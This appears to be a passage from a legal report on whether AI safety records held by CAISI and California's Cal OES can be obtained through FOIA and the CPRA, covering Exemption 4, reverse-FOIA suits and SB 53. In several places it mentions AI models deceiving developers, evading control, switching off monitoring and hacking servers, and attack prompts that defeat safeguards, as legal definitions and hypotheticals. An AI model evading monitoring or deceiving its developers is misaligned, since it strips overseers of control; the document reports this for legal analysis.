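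An agency doesn't have to release scattered words that mean nothing alone, or comments that it can't separate from a secret. The Sixth Circuit accepted that any comments by the authority on a law firm's draft would almost certainly reveal the draft. The same could be true of CAISI's line-by-line comments on a developer's assessment, but probably not of a general remark that the company tested too few languages.

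### Information that is already public

CAISI must release any score that the developer has already published in a system card, if it can separate that score from the rest. But publishing a total doesn't make the figures behind it public. An opinion on LAW.co describes a dispute over tissue samples that the University of Pittsburgh supplied to researchers. The yearly total was public, but the number each researcher received was still confidential.

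Information about a product can be confidential even when the public can use the product. In the Tesla case, drivers could see individual data points in their cars or on their phones, but the judge held that the data Tesla had compiled for the government could still be confidential. An AI developer could rely on that ruling to protect its compiled test results, even though anyone can test a released model.

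In *Seife*, the Second Circuit said it judged an agency's decision as of the time the agency made it. The requester had argued that similar data was already public, but did not say which of it had been public when he filed his request. A developer often publishes its system card on the day it releases a model, after the government has finished testing. Someone who requested the assessment before then may do better to file a new request than to argue that the old refusal has become wrong.

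Challenging redactions can still lead to the release of records. The trial judge in *Seife* ordered Sarepta to check its redactions again for public information, and the requester received unredacted copies of some records as a result.

### The Boeing 737 MAX case

The closest precedent involving a safety review is *Flyers Rights Education Fund v. FAA*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in June 2023. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes within five months killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model, reviewed Boeing's changes and let it fly again. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, requested the records behind that decision so that independent experts could judge the fixes, according to *FlyersRights.org Files Boeing 737 MAX Freedom of Information Act Lawsuit Reply Brief* (2023).

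The FAA found thousands of pages, which the two sides narrowed to 86 records, according to Midpage's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2021). Boeing marked most of them as proprietary. The FAA released some and withheld or redacted many others under Exemption 4. The trial judge upheld the withholdings and redactions and treated the records' importance to the public as irrelevant, according to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions issued Sept. 16, 2021* (2021).

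On appeal, Flyers Rights relied first on the FAA's promise of "transparency" and the promise by Boeing's chief executive of "the most open book the world has ever seen". According to the Department of Justice's *Flyers Rts. Educ. Fund, Inc. v. FAA* (2023), both sides accepted that a company loses its claim to confidentiality if the government explicitly tells it beforehand that the information will be disclosed. The judges found these promises too general to meet that standard. FAA policy also barred staff from releasing proprietary data without the applicant's permission.

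The group then argued that the FAA's own comments on Boeing's documents were not Boeing's information. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the comments would reveal what Boeing had submitted. It rejected the group's proposed rule that Exemption 4 stops applying once an agency has analyzed or "substantially reformulated" a company's information. Three years later the Sixth Circuit suggested that such information might lose protection, so a requester may have slightly more room to argue the point there.

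Flyers Rights also called the documents "secret law" because Boeing had used them to show that it met FAA rules. The judges answered that Boeing's methods bound nobody else. Finally, the group argued that the FAA should have released more of each document. The FAA persuaded the court that further editing would leave only meaningless fragments. A Boeing employee said that even a table of contents could give competitors a "roadmap" to the company's methods.

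A developer could use much of this reasoning. General commitments to openness from its executives or from CAISI would not make its assessment public. CAISI could withhold its notes on the assessment where they would reveal the developer's secrets. A requester could not win by arguing that the public needs to know whether the model is safe.

The Boeing comparison is weaker for test results. The FAA withheld documents full of Boeing's technical data and methods of showing compliance, whereas a benchmark score reveals little about how a developer built its model. The FAA's disputed comments also concerned Boeing's own documents, while CAISI's own tests produce findings that mostly did not come from the company. If a file mixes those findings with published scores, separating the releasable parts should be easier than it was with Boeing's papers.

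None of the four arguments on appeal was a challenge to the predicted harm, so the case is a strong precedent on promises of transparency and officials' comments, but not on how much commercial damage an agency must show.

### An invented example: a 20-page assessment file

Suppose CAISI tests a new model from an imaginary company and compiles a 20-page file. The company voluntarily supplied 40 test scores and 20 prompts that had defeated its safeguards, and CAISI promised to keep them secret. CAISI staff wrote 10 more prompts. The two sides did not sign a CRADA, and none of the file is classified.

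After launching the model, the company publishes a system card with 12 of the 40 scores. A journalist then requests the file and eventually sues in Washington.

| Part of the file | Pages | Likely result | Main rule | How sure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAISI's summary | 2 | Release, with short redactions | Segregability | Fairly sure |
| Company's scores | 5 | Release the 12 public scores; withhold most others | Exemption 4 and foreseeable harm | Very sure for the 12; moderately sure for the rest |
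| Attack prompts | 4 | Withhold the company's 20; CAISI's 10 are in doubt | Exemption 4; possibly Exemption 1 | Moderately sure for the company's; unsure for CAISI's |
| CAISI's conclusions | 6 | Release, with redactions where they reveal company secrets | Exemption 4 does not cover the government's own findings | Fairly sure |
| Staff recommendations | 3 | Withhold the advice; release separable facts | Exemption 5 and foreseeable harm | Fairly sure |

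To withhold the other 28 scores, CAISI would need evidence that this company keeps them private. In the Tesla case, the judge did not accept other carmakers' requests for confidential treatment as sufficient proof. The company could show harm by explaining how competitors would use the scores to find weaknesses in its model or set targets for their own. That explanation is persuasive for the coding scores but less so for scores on whether the model refuses to help with a weapon. The journalist could also dispute whether the weapon scores are commercial, although the D.C. Circuit's older cases favor the company.

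The company's attack prompts describe flaws in its product, so they are probably commercial information. If the prompts still work, releasing them could force the company to rebuild its safeguards and could drive away customers. If the company has fixed the flaws, CAISI would need another explanation of the harm, such as that the prompts reveal how the current safeguards work.

The 10 prompts that CAISI's staff wrote are the hardest part. *Flyers Rights* would support withholding any that staff based on the company's confidential description of its filters. If staff found the others by trial and error, Exemption 4 probably doesn't apply, however dangerous the prompts are. CAISI could ask an official to classify them, but the official could do so only if they could properly find that release would damage national security. CAISI should still release a general account of the attacks and how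 often they succeeded, if it can do so without revealing the prompts.

CAISI should have to release most of its conclusions, because its staff reached them through their own tests. If a sentence compares CAISI's result with an unpublished company score, CAISI can black out the company's number and release its own.

CAISI could withhold any staff recommendation to ask the company for a delay if it explained how disclosure would make staff less candid in future reviews. But it could not withhold a factual account of what happened by placing it among the recommendations. *Court opinion issued May 6, 2026* (Blutstein, 2026) describes a case in which the Air Force properly withheld advice and discussion but wrongly redacted purely factual passages and orders from superiors. A recommendation could also lose its protection if CAISI's leaders formally adopted it as their reason for acting.

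On these assumptions, the journalist would probably get nine or ten pages' worth of text, mostly from the summary and the conclusions. Under a CRADA, the journalist could get much less, because CAISI might be able to withhold commercially sensitive conclusions for up to five years without showing any harm. Without a CRADA, a journalist in a hurry could ask for only the summary and the conclusions, eight pages that would give CAISI the least to redact and the company the least to object to.

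## Can a developer sue to stop a federal release?

A developer can sue to stop a federal agency from releasing its information, in what lawyers call a reverse-FOIA suit. It has to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law for challenging federal agencies' decisions, rather than under FOIA, and show that the release would be arbitrary or unlawful. Its best argument is usually that the Trade Secrets Act forbids the release, and that argument became stronger when *Argus Leader* widened Exemption 4.

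### The Chrysler case

The basic rules come from *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979). As a federal contractor, Chrysler had to report on the makeup of its workforce and its efforts to prevent discrimination. In May 1975 the Defense Logistics Agency, which checked the company's compliance, told Chrysler that outsiders had requested two documents about its assembly plant in Newark, Delaware: the plant's affirmative action program and a government investigation report that Chrysler had never seen.

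Chrysler objected nine days later. The next week, the agency said it would release both documents in five days, and Chrysler sued on the day they were due out. A judge blocked the release and held a trial. He decided that Exemption 4 covered the "manning tables", which listed job titles and the number of people in each job, and that a Labor Department regulation required the agency to withhold them. An appeals court threw out that judgment, and the case went to the U.S. Supreme Court.

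Chrysler first argued that FOIA's exemptions require an agency to withhold whatever they cover. Justice Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Court, rejected this because the exemptions limit an agency's duty to release records but don't forbid it to release more. FOIA also lets judges stop an agency from withholding records, but not from releasing them. When Congress wanted to ban disclosure, as in the Privacy Act of 1974, it did so explicitly.

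Chrysler then relied on the Trade Secrets Act. Under the version in force in 1979, an official who disclosed certain business information without legal authority could face a fine, a year in prison and dismissal. The Court found no sign that Congress meant companies to enforce this criminal law themselves. It also saw no need for them to, because the APA already lets someone harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to set it aside if it is "not in accordance with law". A company can therefore win an APA suit by showing that a release violates the Trade Secrets Act.

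The government had argued that the act punished only leaks by individual employees, which would have left agency heads free to approve any release. The Court rejected this reading. Congress had created the act in 1948 by merging three older laws, two of which expressly applied to senior officials.

The justices did not decide whether the public could see Chrysler's records. They sent the case back to the appeals court, and in January 1980 a trial judge returned it to the agency, according to a Department of Justice list of cases. That was more than four and a half years after Chrysler first objected. Most AI models have a shorter commercial life than that, so a developer can gain a lot from suing even if it eventually loses.

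### From request to lawsuit

Companies now have a set procedure to follow before they go to court. President Reagan's *Executive Order 12600* (1987) requires agencies to notify a company when someone requests its confidential commercial information and the agency may have to release it. The agency must consider the company's objections and, if it rejects them, explain why in writing. Each agency has its own regulations for this. CAISI is covered by the Commerce Department's, which are in the eCFR's *Confidential commercial information*.

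Suppose a developer gives CAISI an assessment marked confidential, a journalist requests it, and CAISI wants to release it. The dates below are invented, and in this example the developer gets no extensions.

| Step | Time allowed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials notify the developer of the request | "Prompt", with no set number of days | The notice arrives on Monday, March 1, 2027 |
| The developer objects in writing | 7 working days from receipt, or 10 with an extension | Deadline: Wednesday, March 10 |
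| Officials decide to release the assessment and send their reasons | No set limit for this step | The decision arrives on Monday, March 22 |
| The developer sues and asks for an emergency order | Before the release, which is due 7 working days after the decision arrives, or 10 with an extension | Release date: Wednesday, March 31 |

The developer has 14 working days to act, or 20 with extensions, plus the time officials take to decide. If it misses the first deadline, the department will assume it does not object.

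The written objection is probably the most important document in the dispute. It must identify each passage the developer wants withheld and explain why Exemption 4 covers it. A judge will normally consider only the evidence the agency had when it decided. The Department of Justice's *Reverse FOIA*, a chapter of its FOIA guide, cites several cases in which judges refused to consider sworn statements that companies produced later. A developer therefore has about a week and a half to put together most of its court case, unless it prepared the evidence when it submitted the assessment. It also has to word the objection carefully, because someone could request it under FOIA.

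Commerce does not have to give notice if it plans to withhold the information, if the information is already public, or if another law requires its release. If a developer marks information confidential when it obviously isn't, Commerce can skip the first notice but must still give seven working days' warning before releasing it. Confidentiality markings expire after ten years unless the developer justifies a longer period.

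Reagan's order defines confidential information by the risk of "substantial competitive harm", a test that the Supreme Court rejected in 2019. Commerce's rule is broader and covers anything that Exemption 4 may protect, so a developer should get notice even if its competitors would have no use for the information. A developer also has a stronger legal claim under the rule, because courts generally hold agencies to their own regulations, while Reagan's order creates no right that a company can enforce.

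The notice procedure applies to information that the department obtained from a company "directly or indirectly". If a CAISI report quotes a developer's assessment, officials should notify the developer about those passages, but they probably don't have to notify it about results that CAISI's own staff produced. The procedure also applies only when someone has made a FOIA request. If CAISI publishes a report on its own initiative, the developer can still sue under the APA, but only if it finds out in time.

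### How a judge reviews the decision

In a reverse-FOIA suit, the developer has the burden of proof instead of the agency, and the judge usually asks only whether the agency's decision was lawful and reasonable on the evidence before it. If the company and the agency make equally plausible predictions about the effects of a release, the agency wins. CAISI's own decision could therefore settle a close case, where slightly different evidence might change whether a judge would order CAISI to release a document or let it withhold the document.

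An agency can still lose if it ignores the company's evidence. In 1992 a judge in Washington permanently barred NASA from releasing information about the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. NASA had dismissed the company's evidence as insufficient or not credible, but had gathered none of its own. More often, a court sends the decision back to the agency for a proper explanation. The D.C. Circuit has done this several times. It gives the company more time but doesn't guarantee that the information will stay secret.

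Judges may have less reason to defer to agencies since *Argus Leader*. Many older rulings concerned predictions of competitive harm, and officials' predictions could be as good as the company's. A developer will usually have much better evidence than CAISI about whether the information is private.

A developer can't sue until the agency has made a final decision to release the information. The court will dismiss the suit if the requester withdraws the request, and it can't stop a release that has already happened. The requester can try to join the suit and argue for release. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that a requester had a right to join, even though the agency also favored disclosure.

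### Does the Trade Secrets Act cover everything in Exemption 4?

The Trade Secrets Act can bar an agency from releasing information that Exemption 4 only permits it to withhold, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *CNA Financial Corp. v. Donovan* (1987). CNA, an insurance company, had sued to stop the Labor Department from releasing statistics on the women and minorities CNA hired and promoted. According to the Department of Justice's *FOIA Update* (1987), Judge Robinson held that the act is "at least coextensive" with Exemption 4, meaning the act covers everything the exemption covers.

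If no FOIA exemption covers a piece of information, the agency must release it, and that requirement gives officials the legal authority they need under the Trade Secrets Act. If Exemption 4 covers the information, FOIA doesn't require its release, and the Trade Secrets Act forbids officials to release it unless they have other legal authority. In *McDonnell Douglas Corporation v. Sheila E. Widnall* (1995), the D.C. Circuit wrote that a company that proves Exemption 4 applies has also proved that the government can't release the information.

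CNA lost because the court did not accept that upset employees or unfounded publicity would cause competitive harm, so its statistics fell outside the exemption. Today an agency couldn't defend a release only by arguing that it would cause no competitive harm. It would have to argue that such statistics aren't commercial, which is how requesters won similar records in the Ninth Circuit in 2025.

Under *CNA*, a wider Exemption 4 also narrows what officials may choose to publish. The Trade Secrets Act may now prohibit the release of some required filings that agencies had to disclose before *Argus Leader*. CAISI's director could have no legal power to publish a developer's assessment, even if they believed the public ought to know what it contains.

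An agency could challenge this conclusion by pointing to the wording of the act, which covers trade secrets, processes, operations, "style of work", confidential statistical data, and details of income and spending, but doesn't mention commercial information in general. The D.C. Circuit treated the two laws as overlapping in *CNA*, when Exemption 4 still required proof of harm, and the agency could argue that the exemption now covers more than the act does. The Supreme Court left the question of overlap open in *Chrysler*, but trial judges in Washington have to follow *CNA*. A developer could also reply that a private benchmark score is confidential statistical data, which the act does cover.

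A developer could also challenge a release made under the foreseeable-harm rule of 2016. Suppose a developer keeps a score private, but CAISI can't foresee any harm from releasing it. A requester would argue that FOIA now requires CAISI to release the score, which makes the release "authorized by law" under the Trade Secrets Act. The developer would respond that the 2016 rule makes an exception for disclosures that the law prohibits, and that the Trade Secrets Act prohibits this one. The requester's reading seems better, because the developer's would leave the rule with almost no effect under Exemption 4, and the Second and Sixth Circuits have both applied the rule to that exemption.

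### What "authorized by law" permits

A regulation can also give an agency legal authority, but *Chrysler* set demanding conditions. The regulation must affect people's rights or obligations and rest on a power that Congress gave the agency. The agency must also have followed the required procedure, which usually means publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

The Labor Department's disclosure rules failed because Congress hadn't authorized them and the department had skipped the public comment stage. The rules rested on an executive order against job discrimination, but the Court found nothing in the laws behind that order to suggest that Congress had considered the release of business secrets. The Court also rejected the department's reliance on a statute that lets department heads manage their own records, calling it a "housekeeping" law that didn't authorize anyone to publish trade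 secrets.

An executive order alone therefore probably couldn't make it lawful for CAISI to publish developers' secrets. It would need support from a statute in which Congress contemplated disclosure. A general power to test AI models or collect information about them would probably not be enough, since the Court refused to assume that a power to gather information includes a power to publish it.

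CAISI could more easily get the developer's agreement in advance. If a testing agreement lets CAISI publish a summary of the results, the developer will have trouble claiming later that it expected the summary to stay private. The agreement could list what CAISI may publish, such as overall scores, and what it must leave out, such as working attack prompts.

### Reverse-FOIA rulings since 2019

AI developers do not appear to have filed any reverse-FOIA suits. They may have had little reason to, since a company can sue only after an agency decides to release something. ONCD, for example, withheld all 28 of its messages to AI companies. The recent reverse-FOIA rulings come from other fields.

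Ryan, a tax consulting firm that helps energy companies recover royalties they have overpaid on public land, won a partial victory in the Fifth Circuit in *Ryan, L.L.C. v. United States Department of Interior* (2022). The firm had developed a method for documenting old expenses and kept it secret from competitors. The Interior Department suspected that one refund claim was fraudulent. Its inspector general investigated, found no basis for the concern and wrote two reports.

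A watchdog group requested one report, Ryan sued, and the inspector general agreed not to release it. The group then asked for the other report, and the inspector general released it without telling Ryan. Ryan found out only when the group made a third request, for attachments and interview summaries. Ryan objected, and the inspector general rejected the objection on the grounds that Ryan advertised its services online and had received no promise of secrecy.

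The appeals court found both reasons inadequate. Ryan had advertised its services without publishing its method. The inspector general had also overlooked a regulation committing the department to keep companies' confidential data private as far as the law allowed. The judges sent the case back to be reconsidered under *Argus Leader*, so Ryan did not win a permanent ban on release, and the opinion has little force as precedent. An AI developer could still use the reasoning if CAISI argued that the company had given up confidentiality by promoting a model's safety.

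Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, lost because it acted too late. The Center for Investigative Reporting had sued the Labor Department for workforce reports from Synopsys and other contractors, and won. According to the RCFP's *Evans v. U.S. Department of Labor*, Synopsys then tried to join the case. The judge let it appeal but not ask for reconsideration. Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Appeal in FOIA Suit Came Too Late, Ninth Circuit Says* (2022) reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled the company had missed the deadline.

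Synopsys had also filed its own reverse-FOIA suit. According to the Department of Justice's *Synopsys, Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Labor* (2022), the Ninth Circuit rejected that suit too, because the judge in the requester's case had already decided that Exemption 4 did not cover the report. Synopsys could not reopen that question by relying on the Trade Secrets Act.

The judges relied on *GTE Sylvania v. Consumers Union* (1980), in which the same principle had helped companies. Television manufacturers had obtained court orders barring a federal safety agency from releasing accident reports. The Supreme Court held that requesters couldn't use FOIA to get the reports while those orders stood, because an agency that obeys a court order isn't withholding records improperly. The first order either side obtains may therefore settle the matter for both. Commerce must promptly tell a developer when a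 requester sues for its information, and the developer would be wise to join that suit immediately.

A 2026 case concerned personal privacy, but parts of its reasoning would apply to companies. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, had sued for recordings and transcripts of former President Biden's conversations with a ghostwriter. The Justice Department first withheld them, then decided to release redacted versions, and Biden asked the court to block the release. According to the Department of Justice's *Heritage Found. v. DOJ* (2026), Judge Friedrich refused on June 19. She accepted that publication could do harm that no court could undo, but found that Biden was unlikely to win the case.

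She reasoned that the department was allowed to change its mind because it admitted doing so and gave good reasons. Biden's claim that it had acted out of political hostility did not help him, since a judge can't reject reasonable grounds just because officials might have had other motives. A developer that has quarreled with the White House might find it equally hard to block a release by calling it retaliation. It would have a better chance if it could prove that Exemption 4 covers the information, because officials would then have much less discretion over whether to release it.

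### When disclosure is a taking of property

If Congress authorized CAISI to publish developers' secrets, the Trade Secrets Act would no longer prevent publication. A developer could then rely on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984).

To sell its pesticides, Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) data on their effects on health and the environment. In 1978 Congress let the EPA publish much of this data and use it when considering competitors' products. Monsanto argued that the government was taking its property. The Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret is property if state law treats it that way, and that publishing the secret destroys the owner's right to keep others from using it.

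Whether Monsanto could claim payment depended on what it had reason to expect when it submitted the data. From October 1972 to September 1978, the law guaranteed protection for data that companies had marked as trade secrets, so publishing data submitted in those years could be a taking. Monsanto had no claim for data it submitted later, because it knew the EPA might publish that data and submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell its products. It also had no claim for data submitted before October 1972, because the EPA had not promised secrecy then and the Court did not regard the Trade Secrets Act as such a promise.

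An AI developer's claim to compensation therefore depends mainly on what CAISI had said when the developer handed over the assessment. If CAISI had promised in writing to keep it secret and Congress later ordered its publication, the developer would have a good claim to be paid for any trade secrets in it. If CAISI had already announced that it would publish what it received, the developer would have almost no claim, because it could have refused to share the document.

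The answer is less certain if the government makes disclosure a condition of selling a model. The Court treated permission to sell pesticides as a benefit that Monsanto got in exchange for its data. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to apply the same reasoning to raisin growers, who had to give the government part of their crop, because selling an ordinary food is not a special government benefit. The government would argue that permission to sell a model capable of helping with a cyberattack is such a benefit, like permission to sell a pesticide.

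Even a developer with a strong claim would usually get money rather than an order stopping the release. The Court also limited what the money could cover. A trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors, so the government may have to pay if a rival uses the published data to improve its own product. Sales lost because the data revealed harmful side effects are not a taking. On that reasoning, a developer could claim compensation if rivals copied a secret safeguard, but not if customers left after reading that its model could help someone make a weapon.

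## What does California's SB 53 keep from the public?

SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI models, exempts three kinds of safety report from the California Public Records Act (CPRA): reports of serious safety incidents, summaries of the risks of a company's internal use of its own models, and safety employees' reports about their employers. The Legislature decided in advance that these reports would be exempt, whereas under federal law agencies and developers argue over whether a particular document is confidential. SB 53 requires developers to publish other safety documents themselves. The public can therefore learn far more about the models that companies release than about those they keep for their own use.

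### The three kinds of exempt report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) put the exemption in section 22757.13(f) of the state's Business and Professions Code. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates, are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

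| Report | Who files it | When | Who receives it | What it contains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical safety incident | Any frontier developer; members of the public may also file | Developers have 15 days from discovering the incident | Cal OES | The date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models |
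| Covered employee report | An employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | No deadline | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power to act | Information suggesting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

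Few events count as critical safety incidents. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, as does a death or injury caused by a loss of control of a model or by someone stealing or altering its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). An event that causes no such harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

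An AI system can therefore break into another company's servers without triggering a report. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake. When an event falls outside the definition, Cal OES may have no report to withhold.

When a developer assesses the risks of using its models internally, it sends Cal OES only a summary. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to write its own software and studies whether the model could disable the company's monitoring. Cal OES gets a short account of that study. The company keeps the full assessment, so the public couldn't get it through a records request even if the exemption were repealed.

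The exemption for employee reports applies only to a "covered employee", which excludes contractors who test models and engineers with no responsibility for incident risk. If one of them writes to the Attorney General, the state would need another reason to withhold the letter. It would probably have one, because separate rules protect calls to the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the CPRA has an exemption for complaints and investigations.

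### What the exemption does not cover

Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" on their websites, explaining how they define dangerous capabilities, reduce risks, use outside evaluators, protect model weights and manage internal use. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain why they changed it.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report can contain little more than the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it has the required information.

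The company decides what to redact in these documents. It may make redactions needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A requester can't use the CPRA to get that text, because the company holds it.

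A developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it never releases. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation doesn't count as a release, so a developer can send a model to CAISI for testing without publishing anything about it. Until release, the confidential summary may be the only document about that model's risks that the developer has to file with the state.

Some records related to the exempt reports may be easier to get, because the exemption covers a "report" but not everything Cal OES writes or receives about one. For example, a developer that doesn't want to file every three months must tell the office its schedule in writing, and that letter is not a report of a risk assessment. A requester could also ask which companies have filed internal-use summaries and when. Large developers file these routinely, so a name and a date would reveal little about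 risk. Cal OES would have a better reason to withhold the names of companies that reported incidents, because a name alone would reveal that something had gone wrong.

The exemption has another gap for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 exempts incident reports "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", so a notice that goes only to a police department seems to fall outside the exemption. The police could still rely on the CPRA's general protection for investigation records.

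From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. The Attorney General must do the same for employee reports. The annual reports are not on the list of exempt records, so anyone should be able to get a copy. They may not contain much, because officials must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are so few frontier developers that even a general description of an unusual incident could identify the company.

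SB 53 requires no annual report on the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many Cal OES received or how many described a serious risk. The law also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but outsiders can't compare a company's public statements with its confidential filings. Only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

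No request to Cal OES for these filings, or refusal of one, appears to have become public. State agencies normally have 10 days to decide whether they must release a record, plus up to 14 more in unusual circumstances, according to CalMatters. A requester should at least get an answer sooner than from NIST.

### How internal-use assessments became confidential

The version of SB 53 from two months before it passed would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments. Wiener's earlier AI bill, SB 1047, would have given the public redacted copies of developers' safety documents and let the Attorney General demand the unredacted ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations.

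Senator Scott Wiener then rebuilt SB 53 around those recommendations. His press release of July 9, 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, promoted it as a disclosure requirement for the largest AI companies. Under that version, a large developer would have had to post on its website "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, but could have redacted it as the final law allows for other documents.

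The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in *SB 53* (2025), its analysis for a July 16 hearing, that the most serious risks may appear well before a company releases a model, and that publication would help "decisionmakers, experts, and the public to better understand and prepare for potential risks".

Wiener accepted amendments at that hearing that added the CPRA exemption. It covered incident reports, employee reports and summaries of independent audits, all of which would have gone to the Attorney General. In return, the Attorney General would publish an annual summary and could share reports with other officials. The exemption did not cover internal-use assessments, because developers still had to publish them.

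Lawmakers amended the bill again on September 5. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the full Assembly, lists thirteen changes. The amendments dropped the audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and ended the duty to publish internal-use assessments. Developers would instead send confidential summaries to Cal OES. The exemption would cover these summaries in place of the audit summaries.

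Lawmakers narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, according to the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reports that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations still objected, writing that quarterly filings were unnecessary and that criminals or foreign governments might break into Cal OES's files. They also opposed the redaction rule, arguing that the law should simply not require developers to disclose trade secrets or security information.

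The committee's case for the bill became more modest too. In July its staff predicted a "holistic" framework that would give "insight and scrutiny" into a model's development. By September, in the California Assembly's *SB 53*, they predicted a framework that would give only "some insight and scrutiny". They still argued that the worst risks may appear before release, but now gave this as a reason to inform Cal OES and no longer mentioned the public.

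The danger of publishing sensitive details doesn't fully explain the change, because the July version already let developers redact trade secrets, security information and anything that threatened public safety. Lawmakers could have kept that rule and required only a redacted summary, as they did for released models, but the final text lets the state withhold even a finding that the risk was low.

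### The Legislature's stated reasons

California voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to guarantee a right of access to government records. When the Legislature passes a law limiting this right, it must adopt findings that identify the interest it is protecting and show why that interest needs protection. Courts must read such limits narrowly.

The California Legislature met this duty with one sentence in section 6 of SB 53. It found that the three kinds of report may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The July amendments had almost the same sentence, but it covered auditors' summaries instead of internal-use assessments. The Legislature therefore gave no separate reason for hiding documents that it had planned to make public.

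The finding also doesn't mention trade secrets, although the trade groups had raised them. A requester could argue that the finding doesn't justify withholding harmless parts of a report. That argument would probably fail for the three kinds of report themselves, because the exemption is clear and the constitution doesn't specify how detailed findings must be.

Reading the exemption narrowly could help requesters more with records at its edge, such as a developer's letter about its filing schedule. California courts have to resolve real doubts in favor of access, whereas the US Supreme Court's decision in *Argus Leader* tells judges to give FOIA's exemptions a "fair reading". SB 53 also directs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and the Legislature named greater transparency as one of them.

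### What would happen without the exemption

If SB 53 had no exemption, Cal OES would have to rely on the CPRA's general ones. The broadest, often called the catch-all exemption, requires the agency to show that, on the facts of the particular case, the public interest in withholding a record "clearly outweighs" the public interest in releasing it. A record's importance to the public would be central to this balancing test, whereas a federal judge in the Boeing 737 MAX case treated it as irrelevant under Exemption 4.

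The CPRA also lets agencies withhold information covered by privileges in the state's Evidence Code. One protects trade secrets, as long as secrecy would not tend to conceal fraud or cause injustice. To qualify, the information must have economic value because others don't know it, and its owner must have made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The design of a new safeguard could meet that definition, but a statement that a model deceived its developer would be less likely to, unless the company could show how competitors would profit from knowing it.

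Another privilege covers official information, meaning information that a public employee acquired in confidence and that the government hasn't made public. Unless a statute forbids disclosure, the agency has to show that the need for confidentiality outweighs the need for disclosure. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the web page for its reporting portal, invites developers and the public to "confidentially submit" incident reports and internal-use summaries. That wording would help the office show that it received them in confidence.

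A promise of confidentiality would not by itself keep records from the public. In *San Gabriel Tribune v. Superior Court* (1983), a newspaper wanted the financial data that a waste-disposal company had given a city to justify higher rates. A California appeals court ordered the city to release the data, even though the city had promised the company confidentiality.

Cal OES could also argue for withholding incident reports under the CPRA's exemption for complaints and investigations, which applies to the office by name. A report that led officials to investigate might qualify, but a routine quarterly summary fits the exemption much less well.

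Suppose a developer reports that a model switched off part of its monitoring, and describes the exact steps. Under the general rules, Cal OES could probably withhold the steps as long as they still worked. It would have more trouble withholding the date and a general description, because the CPRA, like FOIA, requires agencies to release the parts of a record that they can separate from the exempt parts. Under SB 53, Cal OES doesn't have to release any part of the report or explain what harm release would do. The exemption also never expires, so Cal OES can still withhold the report after the developer has fixed the flaw.

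### May the state release an exempt report anyway?

The CPRA's exemptions, like FOIA's, usually allow an agency to withhold a record but don't require it to. A California appeals court confirmed this in *Marken v. Santa Monica-Malibu Unified School District* (2012). To stop a release, a company has to point to another law that makes the information confidential. SB 53 prohibits the release of one kind of report, but probably not the others.

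Internal-use summaries have the strongest protection. Cal OES must let developers submit them "confidentially". It must also limit access to staff with a "specific need to know" and protect the summaries from unauthorized access. An official who posted one online would be breaking those rules, even if they believed the public was in danger, though SB 53 sets no penalty for such a breach. The developer remains free to publish the summary.

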